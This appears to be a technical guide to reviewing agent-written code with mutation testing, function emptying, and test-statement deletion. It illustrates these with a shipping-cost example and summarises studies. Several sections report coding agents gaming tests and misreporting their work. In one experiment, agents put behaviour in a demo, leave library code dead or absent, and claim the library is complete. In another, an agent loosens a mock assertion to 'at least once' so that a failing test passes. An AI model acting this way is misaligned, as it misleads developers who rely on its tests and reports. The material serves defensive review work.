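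Equivalent mutants make it hard to choose a fair threshold. The best possible score for the eleven shipping mutants is 10/11, or 91%, because no test can kill the change from `> 2` to `>= 2`. PIT's developers also give equivalent mutants as a reason to choose the threshold carefully.

A more serious problem with using a percentage to check for omissions is that leaving work out can raise it, as with coverage. If the agent had never written the rule that refuses weights of zero or less, the first two mutants wouldn't exist and the score would rise from 27% to 33%. Stubs can raise it even more. The stubbed address check scores 1/1 because the tests kill its only mutant. If the agent added ten more stubs like it, each with a similar test, the overall score would rise to 13/21, or 62%, even though the pricing tests would be no better and ten more features would be missing.

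Well-tested code can also hide the problem. If the same pull request contained other code with 89 mutants and the tests killed them all, the overall score would be 92%, which would pass almost any threshold.

A list of survivors avoids some of these problems. For the shipping code, it shows that the tests would still pass with a wrong base price, a wrong price per kilogram or a wrong foreign price. These entries stay on the list however well the rest of the code is tested. The reviewer can turn each one into a question about the request, such as what a 5 kg parcel to the United States should cost.

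The list of survivors still leaves out the address check, because the tests killed its mutant. To find gaps like this, the reviewer can group all the mutants, including the killed ones, by the rule in the request that they affect. cargo-mutants shows the killed ones with the option `--caught`. In the shipping example, the rule about free shipping has no mutants. The address rule has only one, which replaces `True` with `False`, although comparing an address with a list of postcodes should give the tool much more to change. The reviewer can use a short or empty group to decide which parts of the request to look for in the code. Such a group doesn't prove that something is missing, since the code may be elsewhere or the tool may have no suitable operator.

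## Emptying whole functions to find code that nothing depends on

A small-change mutant alters one detail of a function, while function emptying removes the whole body and checks whether any test fails. If none fails, the tests would also have passed if the agent had never written the function's logic.

*Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner, 2016), which introduced the idea, illustrates this mistake with a small Java class that stores a number. One of its methods (functions that belong to a class) adds to the number, and another reports whether it is even. The only test adds 6 to zero and checks that the result is even, which runs every line and branch. If the programmer had accidentally left the adding method empty, the test would still have passed, because zero is also even.

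### Choosing the replacement values

A function that returns nothing needs only one variant, with an empty body. A function that returns a value needs several, because a single constant might happen to be the right answer in the tests. Vera-Pérez, Monperrus and Baudry (2018), in *Descartes*, present a plugin that adds function emptying to PIT. Its replacement values are similar to those in cargo-mutants' *Generating mutants*:

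| The function returns | Descartes (Java) | cargo-mutants (Rust) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Empty body | Empty body |
| True or false | `true`, `false` | `true`, `false` |
| A whole number | 0, 1 | 0, 1, and −1 if the type allows it |
| A decimal number | 0.0, 0.1 | 0.0, 1.0, −1.0 |
| Text | Empty text, "A" | Empty text, "xyzzy" |
| A list | An empty array | An empty list, lists with one element |
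| Another type of object | `null` | Usually the type's default value |

In Python, a reviewer can do this by hand by adding a `return` statement as the first line of the function, which stops the rest of the body from running:

```python
def shipping_cost(weight, country):
    return 1    # temporary: nothing below this line runs
    if weight <= 0:
        raise ValueError("weight must be positive")
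    # the rest of the function stays as it was
```

Three variants of `shipping_cost` give these results:

| New first line | Test in France | Test abroad | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return None` | Fails | Fails, because Python can't compare `None` with a number | Caught |
| `return 0` | Passes | Fails | Caught |
| `return 1` | Passes | Passes | Unnoticed |

The address test never calls `shipping_cost`, so all three tests pass when the function's body is replaced with `return 1`. The agent could have delivered a function that charges 1 euro for every parcel, regardless of weight or country, without failing any of its own tests. Line coverage would even have risen from 89% to 100%, because each of the two functions would have had only one line and the tests would have run both lines.

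As with the small-change mutants, the address test fails when the stub returns `False`, so the stub looks like code that the tests depend on. Descartes wouldn't mutate the stub, because it skips methods that only return a constant. Function emptying can therefore show that the tests would pass with a hollow version of a function, but not that the existing version is hollow. A program made of hard-coded answers can also pass this check, since the tests fail when the answers are removed.

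### When a function counts as pseudo-tested

For methods that return a number or text, Niedermayr and colleagues try two return values. They call a method pseudo-tested only if no test fails with either value, and "tested" if a test fails with at least one. Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, use the same rule but say "required" instead of "tested", since the tests may still leave some of the method's behaviour unchecked.

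By this rule, `shipping_cost` is not pseudo-tested. Both studies would try 0 and 1 on a Java version that returned a whole number, and a test would fail for 0. A reviewer who read only the list of pseudo-tested functions would miss that the tests pass with `return 1`, so it is better to look at every variant that survived.

cargo-mutants makes this easier because it reports each replacement as a separate mutant. With equivalent tests in Rust, it would report that 0 and −1 were caught and 1 was missed. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, the developer of cargo-mutants found a bug in one of his own programs with this kind of mutant. The program had to handle symbolic links (files that point to other files), and its tests still passed when a function called `is_symlink()` always returned `true`.

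Vera-Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of values affects the results. Trying an extra value can only move a method from "pseudo-tested" to "required". The published rates therefore probably understate how many functions a hollow version could replace without any test failing.

### Rates in the original studies

Niedermayr and colleagues emptied methods in 14 open-source Java projects. In the six projects with unit tests, an average of 11.4% of the methods they mutated were pseudo-tested. In the eight where they used system tests, which run a complete program and check its final result, the average was 35.5%, ranging from 6% to 71%. System tests run many functions at once but often check only a small part of what those functions do. An agent's end-to-end test can have the same weakness, even if it adds a lot of coverage.

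Vera-Pérez and colleagues repeated the study with Descartes on 21 Java projects and found pseudo-tested methods in all of them. Of the 28,808 methods they analysed, 2,540 (9%) were pseudo-tested. The share was 7% or lower in 14 projects. The outlier was SCIFIO, a library for scientific images, at 46%. Only 158 of its methods were left after the researchers excluded simple ones, and 62 of the 72 pseudo-tested methods belonged to one class that fills in image metadata. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021), an industrial case study, cites another study of 19 projects in which the median share was 10.1%.

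People wrote this code years before coding agents became common, so the rates are not estimates for agent-written code. But the rates show that pseudo-tested functions are normal even in well-tested projects, so finding a few in an agent's change is weak evidence of unfinished work.

The causes are still useful to know, because an agent's tests can have the same faults. Vera-Pérez and colleagues traced seven of the eight testing problems they investigated, all revealed by pseudo-tested methods, to the oracle. In Apache Commons IO, one class copies everything it receives to two outputs. The test checked only that the outputs were identical, so it still passed when the writing method was emptied and both outputs contained nothing. In Amazon's Java toolkit, the assertion was inside a mock, so it ran only if the tested method called the mock. When the method was emptied, the assertion never ran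 and the test passed.

The researchers also showed 101 pseudo-tested methods to the lead developers of three projects, who thought only 30 were worth more testing. The developers usually dismissed simple methods, debugging code and placeholders that exist only because an interface requires them. They wanted better tests for core functions and input checks. The developers of one project, Spoon, also wanted better tests for incomplete new features, the case that matters most when reviewing an agent's work.

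### What small-change mutants miss

Small-change mutants don't always reveal pseudo-tested methods. Vera-Pérez and colleagues found 63 such methods in which the tests killed every small-change mutant. Of these, 34 had only one or two mutants, but `load`, a method in the Java library jsoup, had 69. All 69 made the program crash, so the tests killed them without checking what the method did. When the researchers removed the whole body, nothing crashed and every test passed.

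Input checks can show a similar pattern. In one of the projects, a method raises an error if it receives fewer than two arguments. The tests easily killed a small-change mutant that made the method always raise the error. But they always supplied at least two arguments, so they still passed when the method was emptied.

Function emptying misses many weak tests, because a test that fails when a function's body is removed may still pass when one of the function's rules is wrong. Vera-Pérez and colleagues found that the XWiki Rendering Engine's tests killed 84% of the Descartes mutants, which empty whole functions, but only 52% of the small-change mutants in the same methods.

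Emptying whole functions is the quicker check to run first because it needs far fewer mutants. For one method, Descartes needed two mutants to show that the tests didn't check the result, while PIT's standard engine made 45. Descartes took under two and a half hours to run on the entire Spoon project, and the standard engine took almost 57 hours.

### Weak tests or unused code

If no test fails when a function is emptied, either the tests run the function without checking its effects, or nothing in the tested program uses it. In the first case, the tests need better assertions. In the second, the function needs to be connected to the program or, if nobody asked for it, deleted.

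Coverage of the original body usually distinguishes weak tests from unused code. If the tests ran those lines, they are probably weak. If the lines never ran, the function may be unused, or the tests may not try the feature that uses it. In the cargo-mutants guide's sample run, tests reached one of the two missed mutants but not the other, and a reviewer needs a coverage report to tell them apart. A list of pseudo-tested functions would include only the one that a test reached.

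Some functions do useful work without changing any result that a test can easily check. In SAT4J, a Java program for solving logic problems, 68 tests ran a pseudo-tested method called `learn`, which was meant to speed up the program. The answers were the same without it. The developer agreed that this was a gap and added a harder test in which the optimization made a difference. The cargo-mutants guide gives caches, which store results for reuse, as another example of code that the program needs even though tests may pass without it.

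A program can also call a function and ignore what it returns. If the shop's checkout calculated the shipping cost, wrote it to a log and then charged every customer a flat 5 euros, `shipping_cost` would count as covered even though no bill depended on it. To check for this, the reviewer can leave `return 1` in place, start the shop and place an order. If the shipping charge on the bill changes to 1 euro, the bill depends on the function and the tests are weak. If the charge stays the same, the bill doesn't depend on the function.

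### An experiment with unused libraries

In *Building to the Test*, Microsoft researchers Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) emptied functions to confirm that coding agents had delivered code that nothing used. They gave GitHub's Copilot command-line agent a table component written with React, a toolkit for web interfaces, and asked it to rebuild the component as a reusable library for Angular, another such toolkit. They told the agent to produce standalone building blocks and explicitly ruled out "monolithic demos".

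The researchers measured behaviour with 222 browser tests. A browser can't open a library on its own, so the tests ran against a demo, a small application that was supposed to use the library. The researchers tried two versions of the agent, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and one with GPT-5.5, under three conditions:

- The agent had no access to the tests.
- The agent could run the tests, but the instructions described them as a development aid and "not as the goal".
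- The agent could run the tests, and the instructions left out that warning and some other guidance.

Agents with access saw the names of the tests and whether they passed, but not the test code. Each agent made three attempts under each condition, for 18 runs in total.

The researchers then inspected four features of each library: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. They classed a feature as dead if the library contained working code for it but the demo used its own copy, and as absent if the library had no working code for it.

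| Condition | Model | Tests passed in each run (of 222) | Dead or absent parts in each run (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | Claude | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| No access | GPT | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Access, with the warning | Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Access, with the warning | GPT | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Access, without the warning | Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
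| Access, without the warning | GPT | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Eleven of the twelve runs with access to the tests passed 221 or 222 of them. In four of these, all with Claude, the demo used the library for all four parts. In the other seven, at least one part was dead or absent, but the test results looked the same. The twelfth, a GPT run, never ran the tests and passed 161. It delivered a real library without a demo, so the researchers wrote one to measure it.

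Emptying the library's code showed whether the demo depended on it. In one GPT run with a perfect score, the library had code for resizing columns, but the demo never imported it and used its own resizing code instead. When the researchers emptied the library's resizing code, all 29 resizing tests still passed. When they did the same to a Claude library that the demo did use, 12 of the 29 tests failed.

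Ma and colleagues repeated this for all twelve dead parts, and no test result changed. They also emptied three working parts as controls, and tests failed each time. Weak tests are therefore unlikely to explain the unchanged results, at least for resizing, because the same 29 tests detected the emptied code when the demo depended on the library. However, the researchers had already identified the dead parts by searching the source for places where the demo used the library. Emptying the parts confirmed that classification, but it is still unclear how well the method would work as the first search on an unfamiliar project.

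The study doesn't report coverage, but the demos never called the dead code, so a coverage report for the browser tests should show that the code's main methods never ran. Unit tests that call a library directly can make unused code look useful in both coverage and mutation testing, because they run the code and fail when someone empties it. The agent wrote no unit tests in the twelve runs where it had access to the browser tests, but agents in ordinary projects often do. It therefore makes sense to check for unused code by emptying the functions again and running only the tests that start from a user's action.

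### What the agents claimed, and the limits of the study

The agents' final messages did not reveal the problem. In the GPT run with the dead resizing code, the agent listed "selection/sort/sizing services" among the things it had added. The files existed, so this was literally true, but the demo used none of them. In another run, the agent announced that its component library was complete, but the library had no working code for selection, sorting or resizing. The agent had written earlier that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe".

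None of the six Claude libraries from runs with access to the tests, including the four that worked, had unit tests or the file needed to publish the library as a package. All three Claude libraries from runs without access had both.

The figure of seven out of twelve comes from two models in one product, working on one task, so it shouldn't be treated as a general failure rate. Ma and colleagues leave open how common the problem is elsewhere. The task also made this failure unusually easy, because the request was for the library but the tests ran against the demo. When a project's tests import the library directly, an agent can't pass them by putting the behaviour somewhere else.

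The comparison with the runs without access is also weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers wrote the demos for those runs to call the libraries, so a dead part was almost impossible. Those runs still show that both agents could build a genuine, though incomplete, library for this task. The two conditions with access differ in more than the warning, so the study can't show how much the warning helped.

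### When there is nothing to empty

Across the seven runs with problems, twelve parts were dead and eight were absent. Function emptying can't identify an absent part, because there is no body to remove. In the most extreme GPT run, the agent put everything in a single 1,758-line application file, with no library folder, and passed 221 tests. Ma and colleagues could find the missing parts only by checking the source for each part they had requested.

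Some missing parts were harder to recognise. One library written by Claude had a handle for resizing columns that reported how far the user had dragged it, but only the demo had code to store or change a column's width. A reviewer who searched the library for "resize" would have found the handle and might have stopped there.

In a case like this, function emptying can be falsely reassuring, because emptying the demo's resizing code would make tests fail, which is normally a good sign. The reviewer should check which files contain the functions that make tests fail when emptied. If the request was for a reusable library and all those functions are in the demo, the agent has put the working code in the wrong place.

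## Reading the surviving mutants in agent-written tests

A surviving mutant shows which change the tests missed, but not why. The reviewer needs to know why before asking for a repair, because a stricter assertion won't kill a mutant on a line that no test runs. Comparing the test files from before and after the agent's work also helps, because the agent may have deleted or skipped a test that would have killed some of the survivors.

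### Sorting survivors by cause

To find out why a mutant survived, the reviewer can apply it, rerun the tests and print the value each assertion checks. If the value changes and the tests still pass, the assertion is missing or too loose. If the value stays the same in every test, either the tests lack an input that would expose the mutant, or no such input exists.

The agent's tests for the shipping calculator failed to kill eight of the eleven mutants, including the one on the line that never ran. Those eight survived for four reasons. In other projects, mutants survive because of mocks and borrowed expected values.

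| Cause | What the reviewer sees | Repair | Shipping mutants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test enters the error path | The mutated line never runs | Add a test that causes the error | 2 |
| No test tries the boundary | No checked value changes, but a value at the limit would change one | Add a test at the limit | 1 |
| The assertion is missing or loose | A value changes and the tests pass | Assert the exact value | 3, 6, 7, 8, 9 |
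| A mock replaces the mutated code | The test gets its answer from the mock | Let the test call the real code | None |
| The expected value comes from the code | Both sides of the comparison change together | Work out the value from the request | None |
| The mutant is equivalent | No input changes the result | None | 4 |

### Repairing the shipping tests

The five mutants that survived because of loose assertions all changed a price that the tests already calculate. The tests can therefore catch them with the same parcels by asserting the correct prices, which are 5 euros for the French parcel and 22 euros for the American one.

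The refusal of a zero weight needs a test of its own:

```python
import pytest

def test_cost_in_france():
    assert shipping_cost(1, "FR") == 5

def test_cost_abroad():
    assert shipping_cost(5, "US") == 22

def test_zero_weight():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        shipping_cost(0, "FR")
```

The last test passes only if the function raises the error. The address test stays as it was.

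| Tests | Mutants killed | Mutants left |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's original tests | 3 of 11 (27%) | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9 |
| With the exact prices | 8 of 11 (73%) | 1, 2, 4 |
| With the zero weight as well | 10 of 11 (91%) | 4 |

Only a test with a weight of zero would kill both mutant 1 and mutant 2. A weight of −1 would kill mutant 2, which removes the error, but not mutant 1, which changes `weight <= 0` to `weight < 0`, because both conditions are true for negative weights and differ only at zero.

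The repaired tests kill every mutant on the list except mutant 4, which no test can kill because it is equivalent to the original code. Its condition differs from the original only at exactly 2 kg, where the surcharge is zero.

The reviewer can check other suspected equivalent mutants the same way, by listing the inputs for which the original and the mutant take different paths and comparing the results. The conclusion holds only for the current code. If the shop later added a 1-euro handling fee for parcels above 2 kg inside the same `if` block, mutant 4 would overcharge a 2 kg parcel and a test could kill it.

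Even a perfect score on this list doesn't prove that the tests are complete. A tool that adds 1 to each number would also change `weight > 2` to `weight > 3`, and the repaired tests would still pass because they only use parcels of 1 kg and 5 kg, which both conditions treat the same way. But a 3 kg French parcel should cost 7 euros, and this mutant would charge 5. The line has one harmless survivor and one that reveals a missing test, so a reviewer who finds one equivalent mutant on a line shouldn't dismiss the others.

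### Full coverage with a 4% score

The shipping tests began with 89% line coverage and a mutation score of 27%, but the gap can be much wider. The often-repeated example of 100% coverage with a 4% mutation score comes from *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025), a study of 204 pieces of code from two benchmarks.

This result shows that full coverage guarantees little, but the paper reports it for "some test suites", so it is an extreme case and not the average for tests written by language models. The experiment also involved generating tests for existing code, which is a narrower task than building and testing a feature.

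### Expected values taken from the code

An exact comparison is useful only if the expected value is independent of the code. An agent might replace the test for the American parcel with this one:

```python
def test_cost_abroad():
    assert shipping_cost(5, "US") == 2 * shipping_cost(5, "FR")
```

This is a reasonable check of the rule that doubles the price, but it passes whatever the French price is. Mutants 3, 5, 6 and 7 would survive it because each changes both sides of the comparison. The same happens when a test imports a price or a helper function from the production code to calculate the expected result.

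Copying a number from the program's output is worse, because no surviving mutant will reveal the mistake. Suppose the agent's code mistakenly charged 3 euros per extra kilogram. The American parcel would cost 28 euros, and the agent could run the function, see 28 and write `== 28` in the test. The tests would still kill ten of the eleven mutants, because they would fail whenever a mutant changed the incorrect price. The reviewer therefore has to work out some of the expected values from the request, even when the mutation score is high.

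### Mocks that hide the mutated code

A mock can also hide a mutant by standing in for the code that contains it. Suppose the agent wrote this test for the shop's checkout:

```python
def test_checkout_abroad(mocker):
    mocker.patch("shop.checkout.shipping_cost", return_value=22)
    assert checkout_total(goods=20, weight=5, country="US") == 42
```

The assertion is exact, but the 22 euros come from the mock, so the test would pass under all ten mutants of `shipping_cost`. It checks that the checkout adds the shipping cost to the price of the goods, but not that the shipping cost is right. A reviewer can find such tests by searching the test files for mocks that replace the mutated function. The usual fix is to call the real function and mock only things outside the program, such as the bank.

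Mutants can also survive when a test mocks an outside service but checks only the program's result. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that may ask a bank up to three times to authorize a payment, but should retry only after a timeout. In the test, a mock bank times out on the first request and accepts the second. The correct program then stops, while a faulty version sends a third request. Both report that the payment succeeded, so an assertion about the result can't tell them apart. The test also needs a mock assertion, which checks how the program used the mock, in this case that it sent exactly two requests.

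### How often agents add mocks

*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 TypeScript, JavaScript and Python repositories. Agents wrote or co-wrote 11,035 of the commits that changed tests, and 36% of these added mocks. Of the 158,326 other commits that changed tests, 26% added mocks.

Part of this gap reflects differences between projects. In repositories with 10 to 49 agent commits, the median share was 27% for agents and 24% for everyone else, and the researchers rated the difference within repositories as negligible. In repositories with at least 50 agent commits, the medians were 36% and 28%, a difference they rated as small. The comparison group may include commits by developers who used an agent without crediting it.

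Hora and Robbes detected mocks from names containing words such as "mock", "fake" or "spy", and did not assess what the tests checked. A mock of a bank counts the same as a mock of the function the test is supposed to check, so the study doesn't show that the agents' tests were worse. The results justify looking at the mocks in an agent's tests, but not rejecting them.

Developers can also tell an agent when to use mocks. The browser-use project's instructions include "Never mock anything in tests, always use real objects!!", with an exception for language models. Hora and Robbes found only five agent commits there that added mocks, and two of them seemed to fall outside the exception. One project isn't enough to show that the instruction caused the low number, and the two apparent violations suggest that someone still has to check whether agents follow it.

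### How closely generated mocks match reference tests

Ning and colleagues tested the quality of mocks directly. They collected 165 sets of tests (59 in Java and 106 in Python) for code from 25 open-source projects. They removed the mocks, their programmed replies and the mock assertions from each set, but kept the inputs and ordinary assertions. They then asked six language models and three coding agents to fill in the missing parts.

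The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.7-Max, DeepSeek-v4-pro and two sizes of Qwen3-Coder. The agents were Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. All three ran on DeepSeek-v4-pro, so the fairest comparison for them is with that model working alone.

To measure what the completed tests could detect, Ning and colleagues created mutants that repeated a call to another component, removed a call, changed an argument, added a forbidden call or swapped two calls. They kept only mutants that passed every ordinary assertion but failed at least one mock assertion in the reference tests. The reference tests therefore caught 100% of the mutants. The researchers then measured what share the generated tests caught, using only test sets that passed on the correct code.

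| DeepSeek-v4-pro used in | Java sets that passed | Java mutants caught | Python sets that passed | Python mutants caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 44.1% | 68.9% | 82.7% | 97.5% |
| Claude Code | 71.2% | 70.7% | 79.6% | 89.8% |
| OpenCode | 83.1% | 60.0% | 84.3% | 81.9% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 88.7% | 64.2% | 95.9% | 69.9% |

In Java, the agents produced far more passing tests than the model alone, but those tests caught a similar share of the mutants. The share caught by the model's own tests varied by about 10 percentage points between runs, so the small differences mean little. Ning and colleagues contrast the agents with GPT-5.5, whose tests caught 90.8% of the mutants in Java, but that comparison mixes the effects of the agent and of a different model.

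The Python results are better evidence that working through an agent can weaken the checks. Claude Code and OpenCode had a similar share of passing sets to the model alone, but both caught fewer mutants. The result for mini-SWE-agent is harder to interpret because it completed more sets than the model alone, and the additional ones may have been more difficult.

The reference tests were also stricter than many ordinary tests. Only 30 of the 59 original Java test sets checked how the code used its mocks, and the researchers added such checks to the rest. They wrote the Python tests themselves. A generated test that misses some of these mutants may therefore be no weaker than what a typical developer would write. Strict mock assertions also have a drawback, because a test that requires exactly two calls will fail if someone later speeds up the program by saving the first reply.

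### Agents that loosen a check to make it pass

Ning and colleagues conclude that agents often repair a failing test by weakening its mock assertions. In one example, from a task based on the Zipkin project, the reference test required exactly two calls to a function that returns a database version. Claude Code first wrote a check for exactly one call, which failed. It then changed the check to "at least once" and the test passed, but the new check could no longer detect extra calls.

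For the other cases, the evidence is indirect. The researchers classified how the agents' passing tests differed from the reference tests and found errors in mock assertions in 66.7% of the Java failures and 81.5% of the Python ones. In more than 44% of the failures in each language, the agent had left out a required check. These results are consistent with agents weakening checks during repair, but an agent that never wrote a strict check would leave the same final test. Telling the two apart requires the record of the session.

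When the researchers raised the time limit from 5 to 10 minutes, the average share of passing test cases rose from 81% to 92% in Java and from 86% to 91% in Python, but the mock assertions matched the reference tests no better than before. An agent can see that a test failed, but the failure message may not show how many calls the request requires.

A reviewer who has the session record can look for assertions that the agent loosened after a test failed. Typical changes are from a fixed number of calls to "at least once", or from an exact argument to "any value". If the agent can't cite a requirement that justifies the looser check, the reviewer should restore the strict one and find out why the code fails it.

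A standard mutation run may not reveal weak mock assertions. In preliminary experiments with PIT and the Python tool Cosmic Ray, Ning and colleagues found that ordinary assertions often caught the mutants before the mock assertions could. For an important call, such as one that charges a customer's card, the reviewer can make the mutants by hand by deleting the call, repeating it and changing the amount, one at a time. Each mutant needs only a short test run, and at least one test should fail each time.

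### Removing statements from the tests

A reviewer can also reverse mutation testing by leaving the production code unchanged and deleting statements from a test, one at a time. If the test still passes without a statement, it may not check what that statement was there to do. Necessist, a tool from Trail of Bits, automates this process, but the reviewer can also do it by hand by commenting out one line at a time.

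Suppose the agent wrote this test of an order that changes destination:

```python
def test_order_abroad():
    order = Order(country="FR")
    order.add("lamp", price=20, weight=5)
    order.set_country("US")
    assert order.total() > 20
```

With the correct code, the total is 42 euros (20 for the lamp and 22 for shipping). Without the line that changes the country, it is 31 euros, because shipping within France costs 11. The test passes either way, so it doesn't check the foreign price, although its name suggests it does. If the assertion required a total of exactly 42 euros, deleting the line would make the test fail.

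The same result can also mean the code is hollow. If the agent had left the body of `set_country` empty, the total would be 31 euros with or without the call, so this test would still pass. Function emptying couldn't reveal this because there would be nothing to remove. Printing the total before and after deleting the call shows which problem it is. If the total changes, the assertion is too loose, but if it stays the same, the method may do nothing.

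Each deletion requires only one run of one test, so the check is usually quick. It can produce false alarms, since a test can pass without a line that prints a message, closes a file or sets an option to its default value. Deleting an assertion is also uninformative, because a test normally still passes with fewer checks. The method can't be used on a test that consists of a single assertion, as all three of the agent's original shipping tests did. For tests like those, the reviewer has to rely on mutants of the code.

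## Sending surviving mutants back to the agent

Repairing the shipping tests by hand meant checking two exact prices and adding one new test. A larger change can leave dozens of surviving mutants, and a developer can give that list back to the agent and ask for tests that kill them. This can raise the mutation score a lot, but it is less reliable for finding wrong code because the usual version of this loop assumes that the current code is correct.

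### How the loop works

For each survivor, the agent needs the location, the change and the rule that the line should implement. For the mutant that raises the base price of shipping, the instruction could look like this:

```
Survivor: shop/shipping.py, line 4
Change:   cost = 5   becomes   cost = 6
Rule:     Shipping costs 5 euros up to 2 kg.

Write one new test that fails if someone makes this change.
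Work out the expected value from the rule, not by running the code.
If that test also fails on the current code, keep it and say so.
Do not edit existing tests, production code or tool settings.
```

A script then checks each new test:

```
run the new test twice on the current code
    if it fails both times:   set it aside for the reviewer
    if it fails once:         reject it as unreliable
    if it passes both times:  run it on the mutant
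        if it fails:          keep it
        if it passes:         reject it
rerun the remaining survivors with the tests kept so far
start another round, or stop when new rounds kill nothing
```

A test that requires the American parcel to cost more than 20 euros would pass on the current code (22 euros) and on the mutant (24 euros), so the script would reject it. A test that requires exactly 22 euros would kill this mutant and four others, which is why the script reruns the remaining survivors.

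In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, Otterson (2026) measured how many surviving mutants such a loop kills. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote five sets of tests for each of four Python modules, then received the surviving mutants and wrote more tests. The loop stopped after two rounds without a new kill, or after four rounds overall. On average, it killed 78% of the mutants that had survived the initial tests, for about 2.4 cents per kill. The average was 99% for one module and 50% for another.

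Mutants that survive when the loop stops aren't necessarily equivalent. In the module with the 50% average, Claude killed five of the ten survivors in every run. GPT-5.6 Terra, starting from the same tests, killed all ten in four of the five runs and seven in the other. In one run on a different module, Claude killed nothing because its first reply broke the required format and its second hit the output limit. Terra killed 39 of the 40 survivors there. It makes sense to check why the last rounds failed and try another model before dismissing the remaining mutants.

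The 78% is a rough guide at best, because the study is small and has a single author, two of the four modules come from the author's own projects, and an AI assistant drafted the paper.

### From MuTAP to Meta's ACH

Sending surviving mutants back to a language model predates today's coding agents. *Effective Test Generation Using Pre-trained Large Language Models and Mutation Testing* (Moradi Dakhel, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2023) describes MuTAP, a tool that showed a model its existing tests and one surviving mutant at a time. MuTAP stopped when no mutants survived or when it had tried them all. In the best setup, with Llama 2 on 164 short programming problems, this raised the mutation score from 85% to 94%.

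The tests also got better at finding real mistakes. The researchers generated tests from correct solutions to five programming assignments, then ran them on 1,710 faulty student submissions. The tests detected 95% of the faulty programs, compared with 88% before the model saw any surviving mutants. But MuTAP worked from correct solutions, which a reviewer of new code doesn't have.

Meta's ACH system starts from a concern instead of a list of survivors. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe these steps:

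1. Engineers supply a concern, such as an earlier fault that exposed private data.
2. A language model writes a version of a class with a similar fault in each method.
3. ACH keeps the faulty version if it builds and passes the existing tests. The model also judges whether its behaviour really differs from the original.
4. The model writes tests that should pass on the original class and fail on the faulty one.
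5. ACH keeps tests that build, pass consistently on the original class and catch a fault that no existing test catches.

ACH produced 571 tests from 10,795 Android classes. Of these tests, 277 added no line coverage, so a coverage-based filter would have discarded them.

In December 2024, engineers at WhatsApp and Messenger reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 140 (73%). Messenger's engineers accepted 90 of 100 and WhatsApp's accepted 50 of 91, a difference that Foster and colleagues think may reflect different team cultures. Of the tests they rated, the engineers judged only 36% relevant to privacy. They accepted many of the others for adding coverage or handling a tricky special case.

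Engineers found 73% of the tests worth keeping, but none of the tests could have found a bug in the current code, because ACH discards tests that fail on it. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025), another paper about Meta's work, calls them "hardening" tests, which can catch future bugs.

### When the current code is wrong

In the earlier example, the agent's code wrongly charges 28 euros for the American parcel. A test that correctly requires 22 euros fails on this code. Otterson's loop and ACH would both discard the test. MuTAP would change the expected value to 28, because it replaces any expected value that differs from the program's output. The altered test would fail as soon as someone corrected the price.

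This step did no harm in MuTAP's experiments because the reference solutions were correct. ACH's prompt also describes the existing class as "correct". A reviewer can't assume that code an agent has just written is correct, so the script above sets aside tests that fail on the current code instead of deleting them. There may be few enough of these tests to read. In an earlier experiment, Otterson's loop removed 19 of them across 14 runs.

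*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Meta has since built to find tests that fail on risky code changes. A language model infers what the developer meant to do and lists ways the change could go wrong. It then puts each fault into a copy of the old code and writes tests that pass on the old code but fail on the faulty copy. Finally, the system runs these tests on the developer's change. A failure may mean that the developer made one of the predicted mistakes or changed the behaviour intentionally.

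After automated and human filtering, Becker and colleagues contacted engineers about 41 failures from this and related workflows. Eight were real bugs, and four of those would have caused serious failures. The other 33 took engineers a few minutes each at most, because Becker and colleagues first described the change in behaviour and asked whether it was intended, rather than asking them to read a test. A reviewer could ask an agent to report failing tests in the same way.

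The system can only find behaviour that used to work. A test of the free-shipping rule would fail both before and after the agent's change, so the system would ignore it.

### Finding wrong patches in a benchmark

The clearest case of stronger tests exposing bad implementations is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues in open-source Python projects. An agent writes a patch for each issue, and the benchmark counts the issue as solved if the patch passes the project's tests, including those the developers wrote for their own fix. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to strengthen these tests in two stages.

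The first stage used coverage as a guide. The model read the issue, the developers' patch and their tests, and wrote more tests. It then looked for tests that were too closely tied to the developers' solution, such as ones requiring a particular error message, and made them more general. Next, the system identified the lines in the same function or class that affect the patch or depend on it. The model wrote more tests for any of those lines that had not run.

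In the second stage, the model deliberately wrote plausible patches that passed the original tests but contained a subtle fault. Three language models voted on whether each patch was relevant to the issue and whether it behaved the same as the developers' patch. If a wrong patch passed the new tests, the system wrote a test to reject it, and if an equivalent patch failed, it loosened the test responsible.

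Yu and colleagues ran the strengthened tests on 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents, all of which had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). At least one patch failed on 251 of the 500 tasks. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

| Tests used | Tasks with at least one rejected patch |
|---|---|
| The model's first new tests | 190 |
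| With the coverage-guided tests as well | 198 |
| With the tests based on wrong patches as well | 251 |

Most of the improvement after the first new tests came from the wrong patches. Running more lines exposed bad patches in only eight more tasks, perhaps because the first tests already ran most of the relevant code.

In one task, the developers' patch for the web framework Django converted a database password to text before passing it to another program. The original test used only a text password, so 25 agent patches that left out the conversion passed it. They failed a new test that used a password of another type. Yu and colleagues also examined 100 rejected patches by hand and classified 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes, which typically handled the main case but missed special ones.

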